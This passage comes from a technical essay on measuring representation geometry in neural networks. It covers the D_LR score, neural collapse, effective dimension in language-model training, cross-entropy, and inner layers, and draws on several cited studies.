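Let W be the matrix of last-layer weights, with one row per token and one column per feature. If its p columns are linearly independent, one can recover the features from the outputs f (leaving out any constant term) as

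Φ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀf.

The outputs therefore span the same functions as the features, and no part of the features' variance lies outside the learned function space. In the closed form of D_LR, the share s becomes 1 and the number of directions C − 1 becomes p (or p − 1 if the features can produce a constant, which hardly matters when p is large). This leaves

D_LR ≈ 1 − √(R/p),

where R is the participation ratio of the features. The score now depends only on how evenly the features spread over the available directions. Compare a language model with a ten-class classifier of the same width:

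| 4,096 features | Ten-class classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Equally strong in all directions | 0.95 | 0 |
| Nine strong directions, the rest negligible | 0 | 0.95 |

The classifier's outputs use nine directions in both rows. An untrained language model with evenly spread random features would score near 0, a score that would suggest very rich training in a classifier. If training then concentrated the features in a few directions, the score would rise.

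The reversal also occurs outside language models. A standard ResNet18 for ImageNet has 1,000 classes but only 512 last-layer features, so the same formula applies if its last layer has full rank.

Full rank is also a weak condition, because a direction counts as used even if its weights are tiny and it barely affects any prediction. The recipe avoids this by weighting directions by output variance, but it then measures how unevenly the last layer stretches the features, which is a different question.

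### Collapse in too few dimensions

Neural collapse changes shape here too, because a simplex doesn't fit when classes outnumber dimensions by more than one. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) reports that collapse still occurs in this case but produces other shapes. An orthoplex generalizes the square and the octahedron, and its corners come in opposite pairs.

For example, four classes in two dimensions could sit at the corners of a square. The features are equally strong in both directions, so D_LR is 0. But NC2 fails, because adjacent corners are 90 degrees apart as seen from the centre, while opposite corners are 180 degrees apart.

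A common shortcut for testing NC2, averaging the pairwise cosines, would miss this. The four adjacent pairs have a cosine of 0 and the two opposite pairs a cosine of −1, so the average is −⅓, the same as for the regular tetrahedron that NC2 requires. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that K centred vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(K − 1) whatever their arrangement, because they add up to zero. He withdraws some of his earlier claims that relied on this average. Testing for equal angles requires measuring how much the individual cosines vary.

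### Effective dimension during language-model training

These studies of language models did not measure D_LR, but several measured the spread of the features, on which D_LR would depend. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) took the last-layer features of the final token in each text and computed the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the features' centred covariance. They tracked this measure through the training of two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia.

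The effective dimension fell quickly while the learning rate was warming up, then grew by a factor of two to three, and then fell again. The loss decreased almost steadily throughout. While the dimension grew, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Accuracy on questions that depend on longer contexts improved mainly during the second fall.

If the participation ratio followed the same course, D_LR would rise, fall and rise again. During the expansion, a score of 0.90 would drop to between 0.83 and 0.86. The later rise would look like a move toward lazy training, even though the models were still learning useful things.

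Li and colleagues also tested which directions matter on SciQ, a benchmark of science questions. OLMo-2 7B scored 97.0 percent with all its features and 96.6 percent without the ten strongest directions. It scored 15.5 percent with only those ten and 30.8 percent with only the strongest 50. SciQ has four options per question, so guessing would give 25 percent. Five other models gave similar results.

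In a rich image classifier, the strongest C eigenfunctions contain nearly all the information needed to produce the outputs. In these language models, removing the 50 strongest directions leaves the information needed for SciQ intact. But the participation ratio depends heavily on the strongest eigenvalues, so removing those directions could change D_LR greatly without affecting accuracy.

### Effective rank and performance

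A low effective dimension is not consistently related to performance either. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They varied the amount of data, batch size, learning rate and weight decay, and measured the effective rank of W, which is the exponential of the entropy of its singular values, as a share of the largest possible value.

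Models with a higher effective rank usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, the effective rank varied from 40 to 80 percent. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank but did not always improve performance. Weaker weight decay lowered the effective rank and had mixed effects on performance.

The loss of small Pythia models gets worse late in training, which earlier researchers had blamed on low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M except for how it arranges its attention layers, and its loss did not get worse. The loss also did not get worse in a version trained on less data with smaller batches, even though that version's effective rank was much lower. Low rank alone therefore cannot explain the problem.

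The effective rank of the last-layer features varied little across training settings and correlated only weakly with that of W. D_LR would probably have varied little too, since by definition it depends on the features' spread once W has full rank. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing such measures only between models trained with matched settings, and using them to study training rather than to predict performance.

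Some uses of a language model may need evenly spread features. *ShiftRAG* (2026) examines four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as encoders for document retrieval, where the features of different tokens should stay distinct. In all four, the late layers concentrated the features in fewer directions, and the effect was stronger in models that combine retrieval and text generation. *ShiftRAG* treats this concentration as a defect, whereas in a ten-class image classifier it would be the expected result of rich training.

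### Why features with the same next token differ

If each token is a class, neural collapse would give the same features to every context with the same next token. Abrahao tested this on 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. For each common token, he collected late-layer features from every place in a set of Wikipedia articles where that token came next. He also grouped the tokens into ten categories by their average features, which let him split the total variance into three parts.

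| Share of the variance | Pythia-6.9B | 13 models | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between contexts with the same next token | 88.5% | 79–91% | 69% |
| Between tokens of the same category | 5.1% | 4–11% | 4% |
| Between categories | 6.4% | 4–12% | 28% |

Abrahao describes GPT-2 XL as a degenerate case, because its category centres lie almost on one line. Size made little difference among the other models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

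Even a fully trained model should have this variance. The word "bank" might be almost certain after one text and unlikely after another, so a good model should give it different probabilities. Since the last layer is linear, different outputs require different features. If the features collapsed, the model would have to make the same prediction after both texts.

Abrahao gives a more precise version for categories of two tokens. The features within such a category must vary by at least an amount proportional to the information that the context provides about the choice between the two tokens. For larger categories this remains a conjecture, but the measurements support it. In all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping the tokens, the spread of the token averages within a category rose with this information.

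These results show that D_LR and collapse are not always linked. In a classifier that fits its training images, variation within a class lies outside the learned function space and raises the score. In a language model, this variation lies inside the space because it produces different predictions. Pythia-6.9B has nearly eight times as much variance within tokens as between them, but none of the within-token variance would count as surplus if the last layer had full rank.

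Tokens are also an extreme case of unequal classes. Weight decay on the last layer penalizes every token's weight vector, so a component shared by a category of 1,000 tokens is penalized 100 times as much as the same component shared by ten. Abrahao shows that the best arrangement under this penalty is a distorted simplex in which larger categories tend to lie closer to the centre. The category centres followed this pattern in all 14 models.

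*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyzes a matrix that describes which tokens follow which contexts and finds that the matrix's directions correspond to concepts. Earlier work showed that these directions shape the features of words and contexts. An ideal with equal strength in every direction is therefore unlikely to suit the concepts unless they are equally prominent in the text.

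### Cross-entropy loss

Language models train with cross-entropy instead of squared error. A function called softmax turns the outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as the probabilities of the classes. If the features are frozen, gradient flow on this loss gives

df_i/dt = −T[softmax_i(f) − f*_i]

for the i-th output. The feature kernel operator still appears, so strong directions still tend to change faster. But softmax mixes all the outputs and is nonlinear, so the equation no longer splits into one exponential curve per eigenfunction.

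Adding the same function h(x) to all ten outputs changes the squared error but leaves every probability unchanged. It can also add a direction to the learned function space. Suppose a ten-class network has ten equally strong features, nine of which distinguish the classes. Its score is 0.05 if the last layer ignores the tenth feature and 0 if the last layer adds it to every output. Subtracting the average of the ten outputs before computing the score removes this ambiguity.

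When Nam and colleagues retrained the ResNet18 and the four-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy instead of squared error, the curves changed little. In the ResNet18, the first ten eigenfunctions aligned with the target considerably faster than the rest. In the fully connected network, the drop in the eigenvalues after the tenth had disappeared by the end of training.

### Inner layers

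One can compute the same measures for any layer by treating its activations as features. The eigenvalues keep their meaning, but utilization and D_LR do not, because later layers can use features in ways a weighted sum cannot.

Take two of the coin flips from earlier, x_1 and x_2, as the features of an inner layer, and let the network's output be their product x_1x_2. Both features are essential, but neither correlates with the product, so each has a utilization of 0 and the layer's D_LR is 1. The next layer needs only two units that replace negative inputs with zero:

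h_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2), h_2 = max(0, −x_1 − x_2).

Their sum is 1 + x_1x_2, so a linear last layer can now produce the output exactly. The score at this layer is 0.55. So for inner layers, total utilization measures how much of the output a linear model could reproduce from the layer's features, which may be far less than the later layers extract from them.

A high score in an inner layer can also mean that the layer has too few directions to match T_MP. In the low-rank solution that Súkeník and colleagues constructed for ten classes, the features before the last nonlinearity have only four equally strong directions apart from the constant, while the outputs have nine. Compared with the outputs, this layer scores 1 − √(4/9) ≈ 0.33, although it has no surplus directions.

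Nam and colleagues also compared the inner layers of the ResNet18 trained greedily, layer by layer, with those of the normally trained one. Greedy training reduced the effective dimension of the eigenvalues much sooner.

| Effective dimension | Greedy training | Normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 348 | 608 |
| Layer 4 | 90.4 | 279 |

The early layers of the greedy network also had higher quality in their strongest eigenfunctions. Quality stopped improving in its later layers but kept rising in those of the normally trained network. In the normally trained network, the eigenvalues dropped clearly after the tenth only in the last layer.

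The coin example suggests why early alignment can do harm. In greedy training, a layer's temporary linear classifier cannot use x_1 or x_2 to predict their product, so training does little to preserve them. If a frozen layer discards them, no later layer can recover the product. Normal training adjusts the early layers through the later ones, so it can keep features that become useful only in combination.

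Very weak alignment in the early layers is not a good sign either. Nam and colleagues plotted the inner layers of a VGG16 and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with and without batch normalization. Without it, the early layers of both networks barely aligned with the target, and both networks were much less accurate. The ResNet18 reached 47 percent instead of 78. The plots show a difference well before the last layer, which D_LR alone could not have shown.

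Rangamani and colleagues (2023), cited by Nam and colleagues, found that neural collapse can also begin before the last layer. In such a network, the last few layers may all have low scores because an earlier layer has already separated the classes. Comparing the effective dimension layer by layer would show where it drops.
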